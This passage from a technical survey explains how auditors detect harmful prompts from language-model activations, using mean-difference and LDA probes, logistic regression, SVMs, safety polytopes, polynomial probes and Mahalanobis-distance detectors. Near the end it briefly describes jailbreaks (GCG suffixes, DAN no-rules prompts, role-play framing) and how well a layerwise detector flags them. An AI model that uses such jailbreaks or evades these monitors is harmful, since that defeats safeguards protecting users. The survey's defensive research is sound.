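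Finally, the auditor can train a classifier to predict each example's source from its activation, as Fomin did. High accuracy is a warning that the boundary may reflect the source instead of harmfulness, especially when each source supplies only one label. The auditor can then leave out one source at a time, refit the boundary and see which omitted sources it fails on. In Fomin's data, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B caught 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench, another standard set of harmful requests, when each was left out in turn.

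## Linear boundaries: mean difference, probes and several planes together

With a contrast set ready, the auditor can fit a boundary, and the simplest kind is flat. A flat boundary needs one weight for each entry of the activation and a cut-off. The rule multiplies each entry by its weight, adds up the products and flags the input if the total exceeds the cut-off. For an activation h, weights w and cut-off c,

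score = w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …, flagged if score > c.

The points where the score equals c form a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. In 4,096 dimensions they form a flat surface of 4,095 dimensions, which is also called a plane here for convenience. The weights set the plane's orientation and the cut-off c sets its position. Mean difference, linear discriminant analysis, logistic regression and the linear support vector machine all produce a rule of this form, but they choose the weights differently.

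### The mean difference

The quickest way to get weights is to subtract the average harmless activation from the average harmful one. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes the usual method, which uses the activations at the last token of each prompt and rescales the difference between the means to length 1. A natural cut-off is the score of the point halfway between the means. With this cut-off, the rule assigns every input to the class whose mean is nearer in straight-line distance.

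In the running example, this gives the same flat boundary as before, which wrongly flags P = (6, 0). With the weights rescaled to length 1, its direction is (0.8, 0.6) and its cut-off is 2.5, and P scores 4.8. The error comes from the direction, so changing the cut-off cannot fix it. To stop flagging P, the auditor would have to raise the cut-off above 4.8, and the rule would then catch only 58% of harmful points.

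### Whitening the difference

The mean difference treats a unit of distance as equally informative in every direction. In the example, a harmless point can easily lie 6 units to the right of its mean but hardly ever 6 units above it. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) takes this into account by using the weights

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ is the harmful mean, μ₀ the harmless mean and Σ the covariance within the classes. If the dimensions vary independently, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ simply divides each entry of the mean difference by the variance of that dimension. If they vary together, it also corrects for the overlap. The result is the same as whitening all the activations and then taking the plain mean difference. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives an equivalent definition, as the direction with the highest ratio of variance between the classes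 to variance within them.

These weights follow from the log-likelihood ratio if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. The log-density of a Gaussian class with mean μ at the point h is

−½(h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) + constant,

where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row so that the product is a single number. Subtracting the harmless log-density from the harmful one cancels the constant and also the term hᵀΣ⁻¹h, the only one that is quadratic in h. What remains is

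log-likelihood ratio = w · h − w · (μ₁ + μ₀)/2.

This score is a weighted sum minus a fixed number, so the boundary is flat, and it passes midway between the means. As Sadeghi and Becker note, no other score has a higher AUROC under these assumptions.

To fit LDA, the auditor computes both means, subtracts from each example the mean of its own class, and estimates a single covariance matrix from the results. In the running example, with equal numbers of examples in each class, the pooled variances are 5 horizontally and 1 vertically. The weights are therefore 4/5 = 0.8 and 3/1 = 3, and the halfway point scores 6.1.

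| Rule | Weights | Cut-off | Harmful points flagged | Harmless points flagged | Score of P | Score of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.8, 0.6 | 2.5 | 99% | 16% | 4.8 (flagged) | −4.8 (passes) |
| LDA | 0.8, 3 | 6.1 | 98% | 6% | 4.8 (passes) | −24 (passes) |

LDA does not flag P, and it cuts the false alarms by almost two thirds. It does flag (0, 3), the harmful request on an innocuous topic that the mean difference missed.

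The two classes in the example have different covariances, so the flat boundary is only an approximation. The exact ratio contains the extra term −(4/9)x² because the horizontal variances differ. Omitting this term makes little difference here, since LDA flags 6% of harmless points and the exact curve flags 4%, with about the same detection rate. For any two Gaussian classes, weights based on the average of the two covariances give the highest AUROC that a linear score can reach. In the example, that AUROC is 0.99, compared with 0.97 for the mean difference.

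With a real model, the difficulty is the inverse. A few hundred examples in 4,096 dimensions show no variation at all in most directions, and dividing by an estimated variance of zero is impossible. The remedy is shrinkage, which Mohammad applies by replacing Σ with

(1 − α)Σ + αvI,

where v is the average variance per dimension, I is the covariance of a round cloud with variance 1 in every direction, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that a formula computes from the data. Mohammad measured the effect with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged inputs that are truly harmful with the share of harmful inputs flagged. Inverting the raw covariance gave an F1 of 60 to 64 in three models, and shrinkage raised it to between 86 and 89.

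At α = 1 only the round covariance is left, so raising α from 0 to 1 gradually turns LDA into the mean difference. In the running example, LDA blocks P once α exceeds about 0.16. Shrinkage makes the estimate more stable, but too much restores the error that whitening removed.

### When ignoring the covariance does harm

The mean difference and LDA give the same direction if the classes have equal spread in every direction, or if the difference between the means lies exactly along a principal axis of the covariance. Ignoring the covariance makes the boundary worse when the mean difference points partly along a direction in which ordinary inputs vary a lot, such as topic sensitivity in the example.

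Real activations vary much more along some directions than others. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) applied LDA to replies that did or did not pander to the user. In a Gemma model, the direction that separated them accounted for 0.1% of the total variance, while the largest remaining direction accounted for 46.6%. The 0.1% share is not unusually low, because the average direction in a space of a few thousand dimensions accounts for even less. But if the two groups of examples differ slightly along the dominant direction, by chance or because of how somebody collected them, that difference can strongly affect the mean-difference score.

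*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary prompts with prompts modified to bring out six different states, such as awareness of being evaluated. The six mean differences pointed in nearly the same direction because they all mostly reflected the fact that the prompt had been modified. Probes trained on the same six contrasts in Qwen3-235B were almost at right angles to one another.

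The only direct comparison on harmful prompts uses Mohammad's detector, which computes a score at every layer, summarises the sequence of scores in seven numbers and classifies those. Computing the layer scores with LDA instead of the mean difference raised F1 by only 0.5 to 0.8 points. But random directions gave an F1 of 77 to 80 in the same detector, so its later stages can compensate for much of the effect of a poor direction. The gap between the two methods could well be larger at a single layer.

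LDA can only correct for variation that the examples contain. Suppose the harmless examples in the running example were all everyday requests, with a horizontal variance of 1 instead of 9. The pooled covariance would then have the same variance in every direction, LDA would reduce to the mean difference, and P would again be a false alarm. To benefit from whitening, the auditor needs harmless examples on sensitive topics, although they need not be matched one by one to harmful ones. This may partly explain why Schwarz's whitened method, fitted on a broad reference collection, did so much better on matched pairs than the mean difference fitted on AdvBench and Alpaca.

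### Logistic regression and the support vector machine

LDA derives its weights from a model of the two classes. Logistic regression instead searches directly for the weights that predict the labels best. It converts the score into a probability of harm,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)),

where b is a constant that plays the part of the cut-off. The fitting procedure then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for each example is −log p if the example is harmful and −log(1 − p) if it is harmless. A confident wrong answer costs a great deal, and a confident right answer costs almost nothing. Examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it therefore have the most influence on the final weights.

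Most linear probes for language models are logistic regressions. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) fitted theirs in a typical way in *Beyond Linear Probes*. They averaged each prompt's activations over its tokens and rescaled the entries to a common range. They then tried six strengths of penalty on large weights and kept the probe that did best on held-out validation examples.

The penalty on large weights is essential because a plane can almost always separate a few hundred fitting examples perfectly, and the loss then keeps falling for as long as the weights grow. When the classes are equal in size, the first training step from zero weights points exactly along the mean difference. A very strong penalty keeps the weights close to zero, so the probe never gets far from that direction. Stopping training early has the same effect.

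With unlimited data from two Gaussian classes that share a covariance, logistic regression and LDA find the same direction, as Sadeghi and Becker note, but they can differ when the classes have other shapes. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark give one reason to prefer the mean difference. If a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not at right angles to it, logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel the unrelated feature. The mean difference still points along the truth direction, provided that the unrelated feature is equally common in both classes. In their tests on true and false statements, the mean difference classified about as accurately as logistic regression, and its directions had more influence on the model's output. This is a good argument for using the mean difference to change a model's behaviour,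 but the tilt is useful for drawing a boundary because it cancels the unrelated feature.

A linear support vector machine (SVM) looks for the plane with the widest empty margin on either side. With labels y = +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless, it minimises the average of the hinge loss,

max(0, 1 − y(w · h + b)),

plus a penalty on the squared length of w. An example on the correct side and outside the margin has a loss of exactly zero, and removing it would leave the plane where it was. Only the examples on the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side determine the result, which makes the plane sensitive to wrong labels among them. An SVM gives a score but no probability. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) obtains one by Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to labels by cross-validation on the training data.

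### What a single plane cannot do

A linear probe uses one plane to divide the activation space into two infinite halves, whatever weights the auditor chooses. It therefore cannot draw a closed boundary around known harmful examples. Enclosing a region takes at least one more plane than the space has dimensions, for example three lines in two dimensions or 4,097 planes in 4,096.

The rule also cannot detect that an input is unlike anything in the contrast set. For example, R = (0, −8) scores −24 under LDA, while the harmless mean scores 0, so the rule rates R as much safer than a typical harmless request. The exact likelihood ratio does the same.

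A linear probe ignores movement at right angles to its weights. This helped Tsatsos's probes keep working after a change of model, but it can also hide a new kind of attack. The point (30, −8) is ten standard deviations to the right of the harmless mean and eight below it, yet LDA gives both points a score of 0. In 4,096 dimensions, a probe ignores 4,095 directions and misses any attack that shows up only in those.

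### A safe region with several sides

One extension is to use several planes and flag an input if it lies beyond any of them. The safe region is then a shape with flat sides, called a polytope. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) calls its version the Safety Polytope and fits it to labelled examples.

1. Take the activation h at the last token and pass it through an encoder. The encoder computes 16,384 weighted sums of h and replaces the negative ones with zero, which gives a feature vector f.
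2. Give each of K planes a direction φₖ and a threshold ξₖ, and flag the input if φₖ · f exceeds ξₖ for any k.
3. For each safe example, add a loss of max(0, κ + φₖ · f − ξₖ) for every plane. This pushes safe examples inside all K planes by at least a margin κ.
4. Assign each unsafe example to a single plane z, and add a loss of max(0, κ − φ_z · f + ξ_z). This pushes the example beyond that one plane by at least κ.
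5. Add penalties on large features and large weights, and adjust the encoder, directions and thresholds together by gradient descent.

Step 4 first assigns each example to the plane it exceeds by the most. To keep all the examples from ending up on one plane, the procedure then moves some at random to other planes they also exceed, as long as this spreads the examples more evenly. With a single plane and no encoder, the loss reduces to that of a linear SVM.

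Chen and colleagues tested the method on BeaverTails, a collection of about 330,000 question-answer pairs in 14 categories of harm. The table shows the method's accuracy on the BeaverTails test set after training on all categories together.

| Model | One plane | Several planes | Neural network of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 81.2% | 82.2% | 83.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 80.2% | 82.2% | 83.9% |
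| Qwen2 1.5B | 79.5% | 80.3% | 83.1% |

The extra planes add 0.8 to 2 points on test data from the same source as the training data, and an ordinary neural network does better still. The one-plane version appears to use the same encoder, so these figures don't measure the gain over a plain linear probe on the activations.

The pooled figures are a safer guide than the results for single categories, which look more impressive. For animal abuse in Llama 2, accuracy rises from 60% with one plane to 93% with several. But the one-plane accuracy varied by 18 points between runs, and in Ministral it was exactly 50% every time, which suggests that training failed. Eight of the 14 multi-plane results are also identical for Llama 2 and Ministral, including their standard deviations.

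The running example shows one reason why more planes may help so little. A safe polytope is always convex, meaning that a straight line between two safe points never leaves the safe region. The best boundary in the example is a curve whose harmless side is not convex. The points (−3, 3) and (12, 3) lie on the harmless side, but their midpoint, (4.5, 3), lies on the harmful side. No number of planes around the safe region can reproduce this. The polytope suits a compact harmless class with different harms scattered around it, whereas the example has a compact harmful class beside a broad harmless one. An encoder can remove the restriction by bending the boundary.

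Several planes do not necessarily detect novelty either. The line y = −3 would catch R while flagging 0.1% of harmless points, but nothing in a fitting procedure favors putting a plane there unless some harmful example lies below it. Without the encoder, 50 planes in 4,096 dimensions leave at least 4,046 independent directions in which an activation can move any distance and still count as safe. With the encoder, the safe region could be closed, but the loss has no term that encourages this.

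Chen and colleagues mainly used the polytope for steering, which changes an activation during generation to return it to the safe region. They trained on three attack methods from the HarmBench benchmark and tested on nine. Steering lowered the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.3% in Llama 2, from 55.8% to 3.3% in Ministral and from 27.6% to 11.8% in Qwen2. The encoder seems to account for much of this reduction. When Ministral was steered without the encoder, seven of the attacks succeeded 51.5% of the time on average, compared with 1.7% with it.

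These results measure a defence, which can work even if the boundary flags many harmless inputs. Another of their experiments gives a better idea of the false alarms. When they used the polytope to replace flagged output with "Sorry", Ministral's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 63.4% to 28.5%. The other two models lost less than two points.

### Two planes or one?

Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, tried to find how many planes the polytope needs. They replaced the encoder with a sparse autoencoder, a network that turns each activation into a short list of active features and can reconstruct the original from them. They grouped the unsafe examples into clusters and started one plane from the centre of each cluster. With random starting directions on Qwen2 1.5B, the best number of planes had ranged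 from 5 to 25, depending on the category of harm. With the new procedure, two planes were best for 10 of the 14 categories on that model and for 12 of 14 on the larger Qwen3.5 9B, where accuracy was 95% to 99%.

Uehara and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that each category's boundary has a simple linear description. The evidence is also consistent with each boundary being a single plane, a result that neither of their procedures could have returned. Their search with random directions began at two planes, and the score they used to choose the number of clusters is undefined for a single cluster. The study also includes no linear probe for comparison.

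They also tried replacing the planes with cones. A cone flags an activation if the direction to it from the cone's tip lies within a certain angle of the cone's axis. At 90°, the cone becomes a plane. Cones reached 95.6% accuracy and planes 94.0% in a single model for all 14 categories with 36 surfaces. The shape may not explain the difference, because the cone method also rescales every direction to length 1. The plane method does not, so some planes had over three times the scale of others. Cylinders, which also use rescaled directions, reached 95.0% even though 27 of the 36 had shrunk to a radius of zero. Comparing cones with rescaled planes would show whether the shape matters.

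All these accuracies were measured on BeaverTails, which also supplied the training examples. On a separate moderation benchmark of 482 prompts, adding the polytope to Qwen2 1.5B raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4% to 84.1%. It also lowered the share of helpful prompts allowed from 96.5% to 89.3%.

### One probe for each kind of harm

In the Safety Polytope, training determines what each plane detects. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) instead fitted a separate linear probe for each of 55 subcategories of harm, including employment scams, weapons and racial hate. It fitted each probe on 10 harmful prompts from its subcategory and 10 harmless prompts from Alpaca. The probes used the output of the model's attention blocks, which is one part of what each layer adds to the activation.

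In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data from the same sources. With only 20 prompts per probe, a 10% test share is about two prompts, too few to judge any single probe. To test the probes on unfamiliar data, Shah and colleagues took the highest probability from all 55, which flags an input if any one probe does. Mean accuracy across layers fell to 65% on 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench and 100 school mathematics problems. Shah and colleagues did not fit a single probe on all the harmful prompts, so the gain from using 55 is unknown.

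The gain from combining the planes is probably small, because they are almost parallel. Shah and colleagues stacked the 55 weight vectors in a table and calculated how many independent directions were needed to account for 95% of their total squared length. One direction was enough in every layer of Llama except the second-to-last. Flagging whatever lies beyond any of several parallel planes is the same as using the nearest plane alone, so the combined rule has roughly the form of a single linear probe with a low threshold.

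Shah and colleagues conclude that harmfulness occupies a subspace with very few dimensions, but their design could produce the same result for a different reason. Every probe contrasts questions from the same harmful collection with instructions from Alpaca, so all 55 probes could use whatever distinguishes those two sources. The clusters of weight vectors matched the broader categories of harm no better than chance, and the highest-scoring words on the weapons probe included "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". However, a shared signal need not make trained probes parallel, as the six nearly perpendicular probes in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* show. Refitting the 55 probes with harmless prompts on each subcategory's own topic would show whether the single direction represents harm or the source.

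Harm can also be detected along other directions. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the data and fitted a second set of probes, which still averaged about 87% accuracy.

### Adding curvature when it is needed

Several planes can only approximate a curve. Oldfield and colleagues produce one directly by adding terms to the linear score that contain products of the activation's entries. The second-order term covers all pairs of entries, the third-order term all triples, and so on up to the fifth. A separate weight for every pair would already mean about 17 million weights in 4,096 dimensions. They therefore build the term of order k from 64 directions uᵣ:

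term k = λ₁(u₁ · h)ᵏ + λ₂(u₂ · h)ᵏ + … + λ₆₄(u₆₄ · h)ᵏ.

The running example needs only one such direction, u = (1, 0), with λ = −4/9. The second-order term is then −(4/9)x², which is exactly the difference between the true log-likelihood ratio and a linear score.

Oldfield and colleagues fit the classifier one order at a time. They first train an ordinary logistic regression and freeze its weights. They then train the second-order term to reduce the cross-entropy loss of the combined score, freeze that term too, and continue with higher orders. Every shortened version is therefore a working classifier, and the shortest is the linear probe. Because the earlier weights stay frozen, the final curve may be worse than one fitted all at once.

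In use, the detector computes the linear score first and adds the next term only if the probability of harm is not clearly high or low. On Gemma 3 27B, this often matched the accuracy of the full polynomial while using only slightly more weights per prompt on average than the linear probe.

Oldfield and colleagues trained on WildGuardMix, which has 86,800 labelled training prompts, many of them written to evade safety measures. The table gives F1 scores on that dataset's test set.

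| Model | Linear probe | Fifth-order polynomial | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.86 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.57 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 88.05 | 1.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.48 | 1.24 |

The average gains are small compared with the gap between validation and test scores in the same study. The linear probes scored 95 to 98 on validation prompts drawn at random from the training set, about 10 points higher than on the test set. But for prompts about private information or social stereotypes, the polynomial was almost 10 points more accurate than the linear probe on Gemma.

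A curved boundary helped more on data from other sources, which Oldfield and colleagues tested only for Gemma. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts of which about 7% are toxic, F1 rose from 46.3 with a flat boundary to 57.7 with a curved one. The false-positive rate fell from 12.5% to 8.0%, and the true-positive rate rose from 78.7% to 82.2%. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, F1 rose from 66.3 to 69.0. This is the best evidence that a curved boundary can outperform a flat one on unfamiliar prompts, though it comes from one layer of one model.

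## Gaussian models and Mahalanobis distance

A linear probe scores R = (0, −8) as very safe, even though no harmless example is near it. A Gaussian model describes where a class is centred and how widely it spreads in each direction, so it can also show that an activation is unusual for that class. The usual score is the Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the class mean in units of the class's spread.

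### Distance in units of spread

For an activation h and a class with mean μ and covariance Σ, the distance is

D(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)].

Mahalanobis distance is the straight-line distance from the mean after whitening. If the dimensions vary independently, computing it means subtracting the mean, dividing each entry by its dimension's standard deviation, and taking the ordinary length of the result.

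For the harmless class in the running example, the Mahalanobis distance is D = √(x²/9 + y²). P = (6, 0) is at a distance of 2.0, the harmful mean at 3.28 and R at 8.0. In straight-line distance, P is 6 units from the harmless mean and the harmful mean is 5 units from it, so a rule that ignored spread would flag P before the harmful mean.

The distance is also the variable part of the Gaussian log-density used to derive LDA. With the constant written out, the log-density in d dimensions is

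log p(h) = −½D(h)² − ½ log det Σ − (d/2) log 2π,

where det Σ, the determinant of the covariance, grows with the volume the class takes up. Only the first term depends on h, so ranking activations by distance is the same as ranking them from most to least dense. Points at the same distance form an ellipse in two dimensions and an ellipsoid in more. It is centred on the mean and longest in the directions where the class varies most. In the example, the ellipse for a distance c extends 3c to either side of the mean and c above and below it.

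### From harmless examples to a cut

A one-class detector of this kind takes five steps:

1. Divide the harmless activations into a fitting set and a held-out set, and compute the mean of the fitting set.
2. Subtract the mean from each fitting example and compute the covariance of the results.
3. Stabilise the covariance so that it can be inverted, by shrinkage or by first reducing the activations to fewer dimensions.
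4. Compute D for every held-out example.
5. Set the cut at a quantile of those distances. A cut at the 99th percentile should flag about 1% of similar harmless inputs.

If a class is Gaussian with a known mean and covariance, steps 4 and 5 are unnecessary because D² follows the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum of the squares of d independent standard normal variables. In the example, this puts the 99% cut at D = 3.03. That cut passes P and catches R, but the harmful mean lies just outside it, and 38% of harmful points pass. The harmless oval in the first section uses the 95% cut, D = 2.45, which lets 17% of harmful points pass.

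The chi-squared cut is unreliable for real activations. In 4,096 dimensions, it relies on nearly all harmless activations lying in a thin shell, at a distance of 64 from the mean with a standard deviation of 0.7. The 99% cut is 65.6, so a harmless activation that is 5% farther from the mean than usual, at 67.2, is flagged. Even modest variation in distance from the mean can therefore cause many false alarms.

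Feature vectors vary widely in length in some image classifiers. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared these lengths with those that the fitted Gaussians predict. In SwinV2-B, the lengths varied much more than predicted, both within and between classes, and the vectors had heavier tails than a Gaussian. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, Mahalanobis distance also accepted 58.2% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 31.3% in a similar model whose features fitted the Gaussian assumption better.

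Müller and Hein also found that short vectors received small distances whether or not the image was familiar, so plain black or single-colour images often went undetected. Rescaling every vector to length 1 before fitting consistently improved detection across 44 image models. They did not test the chi-squared cutoff or any language model, but heavy tails of this kind would invalidate the cutoff.

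The examples used to fit the covariance appear closer to the mean than new ones do, because the estimate has adapted to them. Shrinkage also changes the distances. Mixing 10% of the round covariance into the harmless class's covariance reduces the harmful mean's distance from 3.28 to 2.88, which is inside the chi-squared cut. A cut based on held-out harmless points would also fall, to about 2.88, leaving the harmful mean on the boundary.

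A held-out quantile avoids these problems if the held-out examples resemble the inputs the detector will receive. But it sets only the size of the ellipsoid, so if the harmless class is not shaped like an ellipsoid, the region will still include empty space and exclude some harmless inputs.

### A Gaussian for each class

With harmful examples as well, the auditor can fit a second Gaussian and compare the two densities. Writing D₀ and Σ₀ for the harmless class and D₁ and Σ₁ for the harmful one, subtracting one log-density from the other gives

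log-likelihood ratio = ½[D₀(h)² − D₁(h)²] + ½ log(det Σ₀ / det Σ₁).

This rule is called quadratic discriminant analysis. In the running example, the squared distances are x²/9 + y² and (x − 4)² + (y − 3)², and the determinants are 9 and 1. The y² terms cancel, leaving the score from the first section, 4x + 3y − (4/9)x² − 11.4, whose boundary is a parabola.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) points out that the determinant term drops out only if the classes share a covariance. Omitting the term here would raise the parabola by 0.37. This doesn't matter if the auditor sets the threshold on held-out data, because the threshold then shifts by the same amount.

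The difference between the covariances determines the shape of the boundary. If they are equal, the rule becomes LDA. If the harmful class is narrower in every direction, the harmful region is a closed ellipsoid. If the harmful class is wider in some direction, the harmful region extends indefinitely in that direction, far beyond any example.

This makes the classification of unfamiliar inputs fragile. If the harmful class in the example had a vertical variance of 3 instead of 1, R would score +4.4 instead of −35.4, and the rule would flag it even though it is still far from every harmful example.

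*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) handles such inputs separately. It averages the token vectors from the second-to-last layer of a safety classifier and fits a safe mean, an unsafe mean and one shared covariance. It flags an input as out of distribution if its distances from both means exceed a threshold. In the running example, which uses each class's own covariance instead of a shared one, R is 8.0 from the harmless mean and 11.7 from the harmful one, so it would exceed the threshold by a wide margin. An auditor could send flagged inputs for review and apply the likelihood ratio to the rest, which would keep the accuracy of the two-class rule without treating R as safe.

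### Choosing a covariance

A full covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Most variants of the method estimate fewer values but require an extra assumption.

| Variant | What the auditor estimates | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Full | a complete covariance for each class | each class is an ellipsoid, and there are enough examples to measure it |
| Diagonal | one variance per dimension | the entries vary independently within the class |
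| Shared | one covariance for all classes | the classes differ in position but not in shape |
| Shrunken | a full covariance mixed with a round one | the most extreme estimated variances are partly sampling error |
| Relative | a class covariance and a background covariance | deviations that are equally unusual for both carry no information |

A diagonal covariance makes no difference in the running example because the two dimensions are uncorrelated. Suppose instead that each has a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) then have the same diagonal distance, 2.8. With the full covariance, (2, 2) has a distance of 2.1, which is quite ordinary, while (2, −2) has a distance of 8.9. A diagonal covariance therefore misses activations whose entries are individually normal but occur in an unusual combination.

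Sharing a covariance allows several harmless groups, such as coding and medical questions, to have their own means while their examples are pooled to estimate the shape. The score is then the distance to the nearest mean, and the harmless region is a set of identical ellipsoids. (Mixtures of Gaussians let each group have its own shape.)

As in LDA, shrinkage leaves the directions of the ellipsoid's axes unchanged and moves all its variances towards their average. Ledoit and Wolf (2004) derived a formula for the mixing weight α to minimise the expected squared error of the whole covariance estimate. That is a sensible general target, but the resulting α may not be the best one for separating harmful from harmless inputs.

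### Why directions with little variance dominate

The squared distance can be written as a sum over the principal directions of the covariance:

D² = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + …,

where lᵢ is the activation's deviation along direction i and λᵢ is the variance of the class in that direction. A deviation of one unit adds 0.11 to the sum if the variance is 9, and 100 if it is 0.01. Small shifts in directions where harmless inputs hardly vary can therefore decide the score.

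Such directions can also obscure the useful ones. For a harmless Gaussian class, every direction adds 1 to D² on average, so in 4,096 dimensions the total averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. Suppose harmful requests differ from harmless ones by five standard deviations in one direction and match them in all the others. This difference adds only about 25 to the total, so the full distance has an AUROC of about 0.58, although that one direction would separate the classes almost perfectly.

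In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced the Mahalanobis distance method for image classifiers, using one mean per image class and a shared covariance. They argued that if the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the resulting classifier has exactly the form that neural networks use in their last layer. The reverse does not follow, so a network's last layer does not prove that its features are Gaussian. In a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects, the distance detected photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.899 for the classifier's own confidence. Adding small perturbations to the input and combining several layers raised the distance's AUROC to 0.991.

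*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) splits the Mahalanobis distance by direction. The nine directions with the most variance were enough to classify the photographs as accurately as all 512, but their AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.881. The other 503 directions reached 0.941, slightly above the full distance. One Gaussian fitted to all the classes together did as well as one per class, which is encouraging for auditors whose harmless examples aren't sorted into classes.

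*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) found the opposite when the familiar images came from CIFAR-100 and the unfamiliar ones from CIFAR-10, a similar set with other kinds of object. The unfamiliar images stood out in the 120 directions with the most variance but looked normal in the others, which contributed so much to the sum that the AUROC was only 0.750.

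The two results are compatible because house numbers differ from photographs of objects in almost every respect, including details that barely vary among the photographs, while two sets of object photographs differ mainly in content. By analogy, Mahalanobis distance should detect attacks with strange formatting or gibberish well, but do worse on harmful requests in ordinary prose.

### Subtracting a background

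Ren and colleagues address this with the relative Mahalanobis distance. They fit a second, background Gaussian to all the familiar data, ignoring class, and subtract the squared distance to it from the squared distance to each class. This cancels the contribution of directions in which the class and the background have the same mean and variance. On the two CIFAR sets, the AUROC rose from 0.750 to 0.811. In a simulation where only one dimension was informative, it rose from 0.831 to 1.

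They also tested requests to a digital assistant, where the unfamiliar requests had purposes missing from the fitting data. With activations from BERT, an early language model, the plain distance had an AUROC of 0.755 and the relative distance 0.920. After they trained BERT further to sort requests by purpose, the plain distance reached 0.979 and the relative distance 0.976. Subtracting a background seems to help mainly when a model has many directions unrelated to the task, which is likely in a general language model not trained to detect harm.

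With a single harmless class, the background and the class are the same Gaussian, so the relative distance is zero everywhere. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem when they applied the method to harmful requests, so they instead subtracted the squared diagonal distance from the squared full distance. The difference measures unusual combinations of entries and ignores unusual values of single entries. In the running example, the entries are uncorrelated, so this score is zero for every point, including R.

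Bai and colleagues fitted a Gaussian model to prompts from people seeking help and tested whether it could detect prompts from a separate red-teaming collection. Using the best layer of their largest language model, which had 52 billion parameters, the detector reached an AUROC of about 0.85 without any harmful examples. Giving it ten harmful prompts raised this to 0.94. With the same number, a language model with 13 million parameters reached 0.86, slightly above the largest model's score without them. Because the helpful and harmful prompts came from different collections, some of the separation may reflect other differences between the collections rather than harmfulness.

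### A Gaussian over probe outputs

The distance is much easier to estimate if the auditor first reduces each activation to a few informative numbers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They fitted a linear probe for truth at every layer and collected the outputs into one short vector per question. They then fitted a Gaussian to the vectors for Alice's easy questions and used the distance from it to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones.

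The average AUROC over 11 datasets was 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the type of probe. The detector seems to have responded at least partly to the change in behaviour, not just to the name. Its AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.90 on three datasets where the models' answers for Alice and Bob hardly differed, but close to 1 on most of the others.

A version of Bai and colleagues' modification lowered the averages by 0.02 to 0.06. Mallen and colleagues describe the modification as subtracting the diagonal from the covariance matrix, but Bai and colleagues subtract one distance from another, so it is unclear whether the two studies tested the same score.

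### Distances between layers

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, apply the distance to the change from each layer to the next instead of to the activations themselves. Their idea is that an attack forces the model to change course abruptly at some depth, which differs between attacks. The detector needs 200 clean prompts and no examples of attacks:

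1. At the last token of the prompt, subtract each layer's activation from the next layer's.
2. Compute the diagonal distance of each difference from its average over the clean prompts.
3. Rescale these distances so that every layer has the same mean and spread. A model with 32 layers gives 32 numbers.
4. Compute a second Mahalanobis distance for this short vector, with a Ledoit–Wolf covariance across layers.
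5. Score each clean prompt with a covariance fitted to the other 199, and set the cut at the 90th percentile of those scores.

The diagonal distance in step 2 avoids inverting a covariance matrix in thousands of dimensions. It also gives most weight to dimensions that barely change on clean prompts, where Min and colleagues found the clearest signs of attack. The full covariance matrix in step 4 has at most 48 dimensions, so 200 prompts are enough to estimate it with some shrinkage.

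The detector was tested on plain harmful requests and on three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. GCG adds a gibberish suffix found by optimisation, DAN tells the model to act as an AI without rules, and the role-play prompts present the request as a creative exercise. The table shows the share of prompts the detector flagged.

| Model | Clean prompts | Harmful requests alone | Role-play | GCG | DAN |
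|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 13% | 27% | 62% | 66% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17% | 65% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17% | 61% | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 22% | 92% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

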